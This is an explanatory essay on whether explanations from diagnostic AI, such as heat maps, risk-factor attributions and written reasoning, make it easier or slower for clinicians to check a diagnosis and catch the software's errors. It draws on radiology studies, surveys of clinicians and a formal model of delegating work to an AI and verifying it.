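# Do AI explanations reduce the work of checking a medical diagnosis?

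## What checking an AI diagnosis involves

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates how likely a patient is to have a given disease, based on a medical image or the patient's record. It is a type of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians predictions or recommendations about individual patients. A clinician still makes the diagnosis and is responsible for it, so she has to decide whether each output is right for the patient. The verification burden is the time and mental effort that decision takes. Some systems show only a prediction, perhaps with a confidence figure. Others add an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to account for the prediction, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a list of risk factors, or a written argument. Developers hope explanations will help clinicians check faster and catch more of the software's mistakes.

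### A flagged chest X-ray

Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea began running commercial software, Lunit Insight CXR, on its chest X-rays in March 2020. According to *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023), the software searches each X-ray for eight kinds of abnormality and gives each a score from 0 to 100%. If a score is above 15%, the software outlines the suspicious area and labels it with an abbreviation and the score. The radiologist scrolls down from the original X-ray to see these marks on a second image.

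Suppose the software draws a contour low in the right lung on the film of a man with a cough and a fever, and gives a score of 70% for consolidation, which means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in the lung tissue. Consolidation is the usual X-ray sign of pneumonia, but bleeding and some tumors can look much the same, and pneumonia itself is not among the eight findings. The radiologist therefore has to check both whether the patch is there and whether it means pneumonia in this man. She reads the mark, then looks at the same area on the original film without the contour. If he has an earlier film, as was the case for about 63% of the films at Yongin, she looks for what has changed. She may also check his record for his temperature and white cell count. Then she compares the software's finding with her own view, accepts or overrides it, and writes her report.

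At Yongin, the time from opening a flagged film to transcribing the reading averaged 18.6 seconds. Adults read roughly four words a second, so reading a 75-word explanation would take up all of that time.

The check also depends on when the radiologist sees the AI's results. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes between a "second reader", whose results appear only after the radiologist has read the scan, and a "concurrent reader", whose results she can see while she reads. Several studies of chest CT found that concurrent reading was quicker but performance was slightly poorer. Yongin's radiologists could scroll to the AI image at any time, and their worklist showed each film's highest score. A radiologist there may therefore know that the software has flagged a film before she opens it, in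 which case her reading is no longer an independent check.

### Where the time and effort go

Checking an AI diagnosis means reading the output, searching for the evidence, resolving disagreement and recording the decision. An explanation affects each of these tasks differently.

Reading a score takes a moment. Every explanation adds reading, which is worthwhile only if it saves work later. It is most likely to save work in the search for evidence. A radiologist can use a contour to see where to look, and a ward doctor can use a list of risk factors to decide which of several hundred laboratory values to open first.

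Checking takes the most work when the radiologist disagrees with the software. If she sees no consolidation where the software has drawn a contour, she has to look again, compare older films, ask a colleague or order a CT scan. A mark on the image helps little at this point, because she already knows where the disputed patch is and needs a reason to think it is or is not pneumonia.

Studies of explanations tend to leave out the work of recording the clinician's verdict. In a proposal from IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which writes standards for exchanging data between hospital systems, the radiologist accepts or rejects each AI finding, the accepted findings go into the report, and the image archive keeps her verdicts so that the hospital can track the software's performance. In a more advanced version, she corrects wrong results and the corrections go back to the AI system.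 IHE Europe (2025) lists the resulting standard, AI Result Assessment for Imaging, as ready for trial implementation since June 2025. Explanations don't remove this work, but a hospital could use the stored verdicts to see how often its clinicians override the software.

Shin and colleagues did not time the four parts separately, but their figures suggest which ones take the most effort. They analyzed 18,680 films read by 11 radiologists, who worked for two months without seeing the AI results and two months with them. Average reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without. The whole saving came from films on which the software found nothing (10.8 seconds with AI, 13.1 without). Reading times for flagged films did not differ significantly (18.6 seconds with AI, 18.4 without). The researchers suggest that radiologists spent the time on these films judging whether the AI was right and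 describing more findings.

That interpretation is plausible, though the study cannot confirm it. The months with AI happened to have fewer abnormal films. The researchers also excluded 2,472 of the 21,152 readings because they took longer than 51 seconds and an interruption may have caused the delay. This would also have excluded any reading that took that long because of a doubtful AI finding.

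Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found that median reading time in a health-screening group rose from 14 to 19 seconds after Lunit's AI software was introduced. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which weighs the effort of checking against the errors it detects, reports that readings in Collab-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, took longer on average with AI than without it. Those clinicians saw the AI's probabilities without explanations, so predictions alone can also add work.

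### What the software can show

Diagnostic models fall into two families, and clinicians check each differently. An imaging model takes in the pixels of a scan and returns a probability for each finding. Developers train it on images with known diagnoses, and the trained model has so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why it gave a finding on a particular scan a probability of 70%. The clinician can, however, look at the same scan.

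A structured-data model uses laboratory values, vital signs and history to estimate a risk, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate. The evidence needed to check that estimate is spread across tables and months of records. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, describes how doctors using standard hospital systems have to piece together a patient's course in their heads from columns of numbers. The study's copilot plots the data and shows on request how much each item contributed to the prediction. Experts and novices used it differently when they verified a prediction, so the work of checking depends on the clinician as well as the display.

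AI explanations come in several kinds. For images, the most common is the saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the prediction. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, give the example of a warm-colored patch over a chest CT where an algorithm has detected a nodule. One popular method, Grad-CAM, works backward from the predicted diagnosis to the network's last image-processing layer and estimates which regions raised the score for that diagnosis. Its map is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has made its prediction. A bounding box or contour is simpler and marks only where the software places the finding. Whether a saliency map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually relied on, is a separate question.

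Another approach is to show similar past cases. In an example from Aktas and colleagues, the system matches a region of the new image to a stored example that it associates with malignancy. The clinician can then judge the resemblance herself, which is close to how radiologists already work. A related method alters the image. For a mammogram that the model rates as high-risk, it might show the smaller or smoother lesion that the model would have rated low-risk.

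Explanations of predictions from patient records usually use feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved the prediction. In an invented example, a display for a kidney patient might show that low blood albumin raised the predicted risk by eight percentage points and normal blood pressure lowered it by three. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates each input's effect across many combinations of the other inputs, then uses a rule from cooperative game theory to give each input a "fair share" of the result.

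An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, so it needs no separate explanation. For example, CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, assigns one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A doctor can check the total by adding up the points again.

Language models can also write out their reasons in prose, as a chain-of-thought explanation. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), radiologists reading brain scans received a diagnosis from DeepSeek-R1, along with the step-by-step argument the model wrote before its answer. Prose takes longer to read than the other formats, but it is one of the few that can state a medical reason.

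Researchers have studied some of these kinds of explanation more than others. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Thirty-seven of the studies used heat maps or other attribution methods, and 11 used examples.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

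A clinician checking an AI diagnosis can fail by following the AI when it is wrong (overreliance) or overriding it when it is right (underreliance). An explanation is useful for safety if it helps the clinician tell whether the AI is right. An explanation that only makes the AI more persuasive will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

An example with invented numbers shows why an average can hide this. A model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 100 patients and is right 90 times.

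| What happens | Final diagnosis | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician follows | Right | 81 | 88 |
| AI right, clinician overrides (underreliance) | Wrong | 9 | 2 |
| AI wrong, clinician follows (overreliance) | Wrong | 5 | 8 |
| AI wrong, clinician overrides (error caught) | Right | 5 | 2 |

With the explanation, the clinician's accuracy rises from 86% to 90%. Her time per case probably falls too, because agreeing is quicker than disputing. But she catches two of the AI's ten errors instead of five.

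A clinician's accuracy when using an AI model is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*), where *a* is the share of the model's outputs that are right, *r* is the share of right outputs she follows, and *w* is the share of wrong outputs she follows. If the model is right 90% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in *r* cancels out a rise of nine points in *w*. Average accuracy can therefore hide more overreliance when the model is more accurate.

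Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected diagnostic decisions. Six had mixed results, often because explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

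Wrong diagnoses also differ in the harm they do to the patient. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, while a missed pneumonia may go untreated. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians with AI scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers used the known diagnoses to label each prediction as potentially helpful or harmful, and in one condition they withheld some of the harmful ones. This reduced the damage from wrong AI advice overall but increased the number of missed diagnoses. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this trade-off.

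Explanations also help less when the software misses disease. If the Yongin software scores every finding below 15%, it draws no contour, so the radiologist has no marked area to check. These were also the films on which AI saved time. Shin and colleagues did not assess whether the software's results were accurate, so it is unclear from their figures whether radiologists were rightly reassured or looked less carefully.

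Few studies measure these things directly. Only six of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, reports that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance, but a clinician can understand and trust an explanation and still follow it to the wrong diagnosis.

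### The comparison that isolates the explanation

To learn what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone. The model, the predictions and the mix of cases should be the same in both conditions, and enough predictions should be wrong to show whether clinicians notice the errors.

Many studies compare AI with explanation against no AI at all, which combines the effect of having a prediction with the effect of having reasons for it. In the DeepSeek-R1 study, radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% unassisted to 90.6% with the model's diagnoses and reasoning, and reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. These large gains would matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool, but they don't show whether the reasoning contributed anything, because no radiologist in the comparison saw the diagnoses without it. The Yongin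 study has the same limit, since its radiologists saw either both scores and contours or neither.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons, most of them residents, to grade brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons first graded each scan unaided, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map that explained it. Average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The prediction therefore added 5.2 points and the explanation 0.8, and chance could easily have produced the 0.8-point gain (p = 0.35). The surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and they ended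 up about as accurate as the model, which scored 88% on these scans.

The choice of baseline can change how the same result looks in a summary. Ud Din and colleagues accepted either "no explanation" or "no AI" as the baseline for diagnostic accuracy. They cite the surgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect and also report, accurately in both cases, that the heat map brought no significant improvement. Because they accepted either baseline, their count of 23 positive studies out of 34 mixes evidence about AI with evidence about explanations, and it probably overstates the benefit of explanations.

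In the neurosurgeon study, surgeons always saw the heat map last, after they had answered twice, so there was no way to tell whether seeing it at the outset would have shortened the check. Randomly assigning cases to one display or the other would avoid that problem. The model was also 88% accurate on 25 scans, which means it was wrong on three, and that is very few for learning whether a heat map helps a surgeon catch the AI's mistakes.

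## The case for models that explain themselves

Supporters of explainable AI argue that explanations let a clinician check the grounds for a prediction without repeating the whole diagnosis. If she sees only a 70% risk of pneumonia, she can accept the figure because the model is usually right, or she can work up the patient as though the software did not exist. Accepting the figure leaves it unchecked, and a full workup loses any time the software saved.

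### What reasons could add

The simplest benefit of an explanation is that it shows clinicians where to look. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends that an explanation identify the evidence behind the output, its uncertainty, its limitations and how it bears on the decision. An endoscopist, for example, may need to see where a lesion is and which features point to competing diagnoses. Most heat maps and contours show only the location, which is little help when the diagnosis is in dispute.

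Explanations may also show that a prediction is poorly founded. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with laboratory testing. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test, but they cannot explain why a particular sample gave its result. With AI, developers can often supply both a general ranking of the inputs that matter and a list of those that mattered for a particular patient. A doctor can check that list for signs of a false prediction, such as an unusual pattern of values in a patient unlike those in the training data.

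Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays but did badly at other hospitals. It had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used only for high-risk patients in intensive care. A radiologist who knew this could dismiss the prediction immediately. But the researchers use the example mainly to show why developers should look for such faults before a model reaches the clinic. Those checks would protect patients without adding anything to the radiologist's screen.

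They also distinguish systematic errors, which come from bias in the training data, from random errors, which come from noise and recording mistakes. Explanations are better suited to catching systematic errors, because if a model relies on the wrong feature, its explanations will show the same odd reason in case after case. The reasons shown for a random error can look sensible. The display may list low albumin, old age and fast breathing, all medically relevant, for a patient who does not have the disease. The doctor would catch that error only if she knew, for example, that someone had mistyped the albumin value.

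An explanation may let a clinician reject a prediction without redoing the diagnosis, most clearly when it contradicts the prediction. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) includes a sample display with a diagnosis of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but the AI-written report below it describes a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and otherwise clear lungs. A radiologist who reads both knows within seconds that something is wrong, but still has to look at the film to find out what the patient has.

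*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations matter most in low- and middle-income countries. Doctors there who doubt an AI result are less likely to be able to order another test or ask a subspecialist, so they may have to judge the result largely by its explanation. However, they also have fewer facts to check the explanation against.

### When checking is worth the effort

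All these arguments assume that the clinician will make the check if it becomes easier. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, offer a mathematical model of that choice. A worker can do a task by hand or hand it to an AI, and if she hands it over she decides how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. For a task handed to the AI:

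chance of success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

cost = C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_a | Probability that the AI gets the task right |
| p_w | Probability that the worker gets it right by herself |
| s | Effort she puts into checking, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible) |
| φ(s) | Probability that she detects an AI error when she checks with effort s |
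| C_a | Cost of running the AI, often close to zero |
| C_v(s) | Cost to her of checking with effort s |
| C_w | Cost to her of doing the task by hand |

The first formula adds the probability that the AI is right to the probability that it is wrong but the worker notices and gets the answer right herself. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the worker is right 85% of the time, and she detects half of the AI's errors. The chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 94%, compared with 90% if she doesn't check. The second formula adds the costs of running the AI, checking its answers, and redoing the tasks in which she finds an error.

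A worker who makes no effort detects no errors, so φ(0) = 0. Each further bit of effort catches fewer additional errors and is harder than the last, because she finds the obvious mistakes first and then has to recalculate results or consult an expert. In the model, the worker never rejects a correct output, so underreliance is left out. This matters because one possible benefit of explanations is that clinicians override the AI less often when it is right.

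The worker weighs the rewards of success and the losses from failure against these costs. Her best choice is always to do every task herself, hand them all over and check the results, or hand them all over without checking. Each extra task she hands over changes her payoff by the same amount, so she has no reason to mix these approaches.

A worker checks only if her first bit of effort catches enough errors to be worthwhile, so a small difference in checking ability can determine whether she checks at all. Someone just below the ability needed accepts everything the AI produces, while someone just above it checks only lightly.

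The jump is larger for workers who are fast by hand. In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Applying the paper's formulas to a fairly fast worker shows that she does everything by hand when her checking ability is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.36, she hands everything to the AI and checks it at about three-quarters of full effort. She then catches about 35% of its errors and succeeds about 74% of the time, compared with 75% by hand. The switch saves her work but gives her employer slightly worse results, even though she became better at checking and acted rationally throughout.

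Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show how to fill in the formulas from real data, using one clinician's 38 chest X-ray cases from the Collab-CXR dataset. A case counted as correct only if the clinician's answers matched the experts' on all 14 findings. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right without the AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI by itself got 36.8% right. With the AI, the clinician's average time per case fell from 172.5 seconds to 116.8, although AI made readings longer across the dataset as a whole. According to their model, checking took about 107 of those 117 seconds and caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.

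These figures illustrate how a check can take a lot of time and find very little, but they are weak evidence that it usually does. With 38 cases, the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case. The researchers present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not a test of it.

### What an explanation could change

The formulas have no term for explanations, so applying them to explanations goes beyond what Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi claim. Still, applying them shows how the same explanation could help or harm. An explanation can lower C_v, the work of checking, if a contour spares the radiologist from searching the image. It can raise φ, the share of errors she detects for a given effort, if it exposes a bad reason for the AI's answer. But she also has to read the explanation, which adds to C_v in every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right. And it can lower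 φ if she accepts a wrong answer because the reason given is plausible.

An explanation might also make it less work to correct an error. In the basic model, the worker redoes the whole task. In one extension, she redoes only part of it. Supporters of explanations have something similar in mind when they say that a clinician can reject a prediction without starting again. Redoing only part of the task makes checking more attractive, but the researchers found that the overall pattern of behavior stayed essentially the same.

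In a hypothetical example, a clinician checks 1,000 AI diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. With predictions alone, she spends 60 seconds on each check and catches 50% of the errors. One kind of explanation makes her faster but more inclined to accept the AI's diagnoses, so she spends 50 seconds and catches 40%. Another takes longer to read but gives her better reasons to doubt a diagnosis, so she spends 65 seconds and catches 60%.

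| | Prediction alone | Faster, persuasive explanation | Slower, informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Total checking time | 16.7 hours | 13.9 hours | 18.1 hours |
| AI errors caught | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| AI errors missed | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Errors caught per hour | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The persuasive explanation saves the clinician about 2.8 hours but lets 10 more errors through, which is about 17 minutes saved per extra missed error. She could not make up the loss by spending the saved time on more checks, because at her original rate of catching three errors an hour, she would catch only about eight. The cost formula makes the explanation look even better because she also has 10 fewer cases to redo, and a hospital that recorded only her working time would likewise count those missed errors as a saving.

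With the informative explanation, checking takes 1.4 hours longer and catches 10 more errors, or about eight extra minutes for each. If the errors are missed cancers, that is probably a good use of a radiologist's time. An explanation can therefore be worth having even if it makes checking slower, and the common claim that explanations will save time is not the best argument for them.

Experiments support the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had participants find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the explanation, people followed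 wrong advice less often when they had explanations. This reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to check. In a separate experiment, people relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more money for a correct answer.

The researchers suggest that many earlier studies found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. That account is reasonable, but a maze is an unusually favorable test because anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it runs into a wall. A list of risk factors doesn't settle a diagnosis, since every factor on it may be correct and the patient may still not have the disease.

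### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians mostly say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 people, whom they describe as physicians, although 15% were medical students. Among all respondents, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% agreed strongly. They also rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-rays, and no explanation, from 1 to 5. For speed, they gave 3.82 to a bounding box with a written report, 2.64 to no explanation and 2.06 to a heat map. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not report timing anyone.

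The same participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each explanation format. Across all formats, 50% trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most wrong answers, but even with the favorite, the box with a report, 32% of answers were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. The ranking is uncertain because each format had only one incorrect diagnosis, and some formats may have had a harder case. Still, the overall result is a reason not to choose a format by asking clinicians which one they like.

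In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues found similar enthusiasm among 39 nurses and physicians who saw explanations of a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. On a scale from −2 to +2, average agreement that an explanation had increased trust in the model was 0.40. About 77% wanted to see only the few most important factors, which would at least limit the reading. But all five patients in the study were high-risk cases, and a clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study couldn't show whether explanations would have raised trust just as much in a false alarm.

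People who trust an AI more may check it less. When Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi let the worker overestimate the AI's accuracy, she handed over too much work and the results got worse. Explanations could have the same effect if they raise trust in a model whether or not it is right.

Clinicians also want explanations more in some situations than in others. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Six said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is, and two said it depends on experience, with one senior nurse saying junior staff need explanations most. Junior staff may also be the least able to spot a bad explanation. In the dermatology experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations, including some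 written by language models, made lay participants more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. This did not worry most participants as long as the alert was correct, which it always was in the interviews. A nurse on a ward does not yet know whether an alert is correct, and if two methods give her different reasons for it, she has little basis for using either one to check it.

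*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Several participants commented that explanations had helped when they were unsure, and one wrote that the explanation had served as confirmation. That participant may have used the explanation to check the software's result, or may have already decided to agree with it.

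The most specific account of when a clinician would use an explanation comes from HIV care. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff at a clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians. The staff tried a mock-up of software that estimates the risk of viral failure, in which treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. The mock-up showed three hypothetical patients, each with a preset risk level and the factors that had supposedly contributed to it.

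Some participants wanted a detailed breakdown they could act on. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk of viral failure, with homelessness accounting for 15% of that risk. A social worker might then help the patient find housing. The same participant had little use for the risk score, because viral load already showed which patients were in trouble. These clinicians would use an explanation mainly to guide treatment and only partly to check the AI.

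Another participant would open the explanation only if the software's estimate differed from her own, for example if it rated a patient high-risk and she considered the risk moderate. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which brings together interview studies of diagnostic AI, likewise reports that people consider explanations crucial particularly when the AI and the clinician disagree. The evidence from the HIV clinic is limited because it comes from one site and from people imagining how they would use a working system. The participants also saw raw output from the explanation method, which may have put some of them off.

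If clinicians opened explanations only when they disagreed with the software, they would avoid most of the extra reading, though the explanations would do less for safety. An explanation can help a clinician settle a disagreement, and it may stop her from overriding a correct prediction. But she would not open it if she and the software made the same mistake, or if she saw the software's score before forming her own view and went along with it. In both cases, the explanation might have made her doubt the prediction.

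## The case for giving a prediction and leaving the checking to clinicians

Critics of explainable AI also want clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, but they doubt that explaining a single prediction helps. They would give the clinician a prediction from a thoroughly tested model and let her check it against the patient. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend over time. They object that many arguments for explanations assume an opaque model makes the decision by itself. A radiologist who sees only a score of 70% for consolidation can still draw on the film, the patient's history and her own training.

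### An explanation also needs checking

The best-known statement of this view is a 2021 article by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept that explanations can show how a model behaves across many cases, but not that a clinician can use them to judge whether to trust a prediction for one patient. Their argument, as summarized in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), is that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of an individual case is sensible, so they rely on intuition without good grounds.

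Suppose a heat map is brightest low in the right lung of the man with a cough and a fever. The radiologist sees consolidation there, but the edge of the diaphragm or a monitoring wire might lie in the same area, and the map shows only the location. She has to guess which of these the model responded to, and she will probably choose the consolidation because it makes medical sense. So she has to judge the explanation as well as the diagnosis, and she can't test her judgment of the explanation.

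Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, accept that this is a problem for images but think it is less serious for patient records. A doctor can't interpret a single pixel, but she knows what blood glucose and body mass index are and can consider whether they are sensible grounds for a prediction. This difference is real but limited, because she may know that high glucose is relevant and still not know whether it should have raised this patient's risk by three percentage points or 12.

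Ghassemi and her coauthors recommend rigorous validation of the model instead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 seminar in which she had made a similar case. She argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population in its training data. She saw a use for explanations in audits, where specialists look for flaws and biases in the model.

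### The comparison with drugs

Doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for decades, and according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, its mechanism is still unknown. If good trials are enough to justify prescribing lithium, the argument goes, they should also be enough to justify using a diagnostic model. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against straightforward uses of opaque AI, credits this argument to Alex John London and calls it the best objection to its own position.

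The comparison with drugs is a good answer to the claim that doctors should never act on something they cannot explain, but it is less convincing about how much a trial of a model proves. Blackman and Veerapen quote a rebuttal that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable.

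A change in the patients can affect the reliability of a model's flags as much as a change in the images. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. In an emergency department where 20% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 films produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so about 69% of flags are correct. In a screening clinic where 2% have pneumonia, 1,000 films produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so about 16% are correct. The heat maps could look just as convincing in both places, but a test on the clinic's own patients would reveal the difference.

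A second rebuttal is that a doctor knows her own reasons for prescribing lithium but not which factors an opaque model weighed. She can decide against lithium if her patient belongs to an age or ethnic group that the trials barely included. But she could make much the same judgment about a model if its developers published who was in the training and test data, which is close to what Ghassemi wants doctors to have.

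The comparison between drugs and AI diagnoses is weakest on what happens after the decision. A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch the patient and stop the drug if it does not help. She has to work this way because lithium's mechanism is unknown, so no laboratory test predicts who will respond. A missed cancer, however, may not be discovered for months, and by then the patient may be at another hospital. Average results from a trial are therefore a weaker safeguard for a diagnosis than for a drug, and a clinician still needs some way to check the individual case.

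Cinà and colleagues add that clinicians are required to understand some tools better than others. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for instance, because the operator needs to control the ways the machine can fail. This is a fair point, but it supports training clinicians in a model's known weaknesses at least as much as it supports explaining every prediction.

### Mazes and diagnoses

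*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the general argument that an explanation helps with an individual case only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. In practice, this means the user can check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take.

Their main example is a maze, much like those in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The user has to say whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers yes and draws a route, she can check the route at a glance. If it answers yes without drawing one, she has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself.

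Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems in which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. An example is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. Finding such a coloring may take a huge amount of trial and error, but anyone can check one by looking at each link once.

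A doctor can rarely check a diagnosis as directly as a user can check a maze route against the walls. A maze with three exits, where the user has to find the nearest, is closer to the doctor's problem. If the AI names one exit and draws the route to it, the user can confirm that the route is open, but cannot tell whether another exit is nearer without also seeing the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. Doctors face a similar choice when several diseases could account for the same findings. A list of reasons for pneumonia covers only one of the possible diagnoses. An explanation that also set out the case for a tumor and for bleeding would be more useful, though it would take longer to read.

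Some diagnostic tasks are more like the simple maze. If the software outlines a fracture, a radiologist can often see the break once she knows where to look. But if she sees no break inside the outline, the patient may still have one elsewhere, just as a maze may still have a way out when the proposed route crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations usually fail to expose mistakes. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer, which could lead the user to reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. Fok and Weld accept that some flaws are obvious, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on an artifact outside the lung, but think such cases are rare.

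On this account, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less for a single decision than many researchers assume. A justification unrelated to how the model reached its answer still helps if the doctor can use it to confirm the answer. A complete list of the model's numerical weights would be perfectly faithful, but the doctor couldn't check a diagnosis with it.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, people with AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in all five. In three more, people with explanations also did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The other 21 showed no such gain. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known,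 and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgment. Only one result came from a medical task, the treatment of sepsis, and none came from diagnosis.

### What a hospital would need instead

A hospital that does without explanations needs other grounds for trusting a model. The most important is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Ideally, the hospital would also test the model on its own patients. Cinà and colleagues warn that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. They suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial, and Ghassemi's position is compatible with that use.

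The clinician also needs a well-calibrated confidence figure, meaning that about 70% of the findings to which the model gives a 70% probability are present. She can then look harder at doubtful cases, and the hospital could use the same figure to decide which outputs need a full check. Fok and Weld describe another approach, in which the user learns what kind of mistakes the model makes. If it rarely produces false positives, she can accept its positive findings and concentrate on the films it labels normal. For this she needs reliable data on the model's past errors, but not explanations of its predictions.

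Those figures can go out of date, so the hospital has to keep monitoring the model. Ghassemi gave the example of a new disease or a pandemic that arrives before developers have updated their models. Records of when clinicians accepted or rejected an AI finding would help, because a sudden rise in rejections suggests that something has changed. They would not reveal errors that clinicians had accepted, so the hospital also has to compare predictions with what patients later turned out to have.

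Finally, the clinician has to be able to make the diagnosis herself. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who use an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them recognize every correct answer. They accept those answers and do the remaining 90% of cases themselves. Avery is 80% accurate alone, so her accuracy with the AI is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Blake is 50% accurate alone and reaches only 55%. Both spot every AI error, but they still have to find the right answer themselves, and Blake gets half of those cases wrong.

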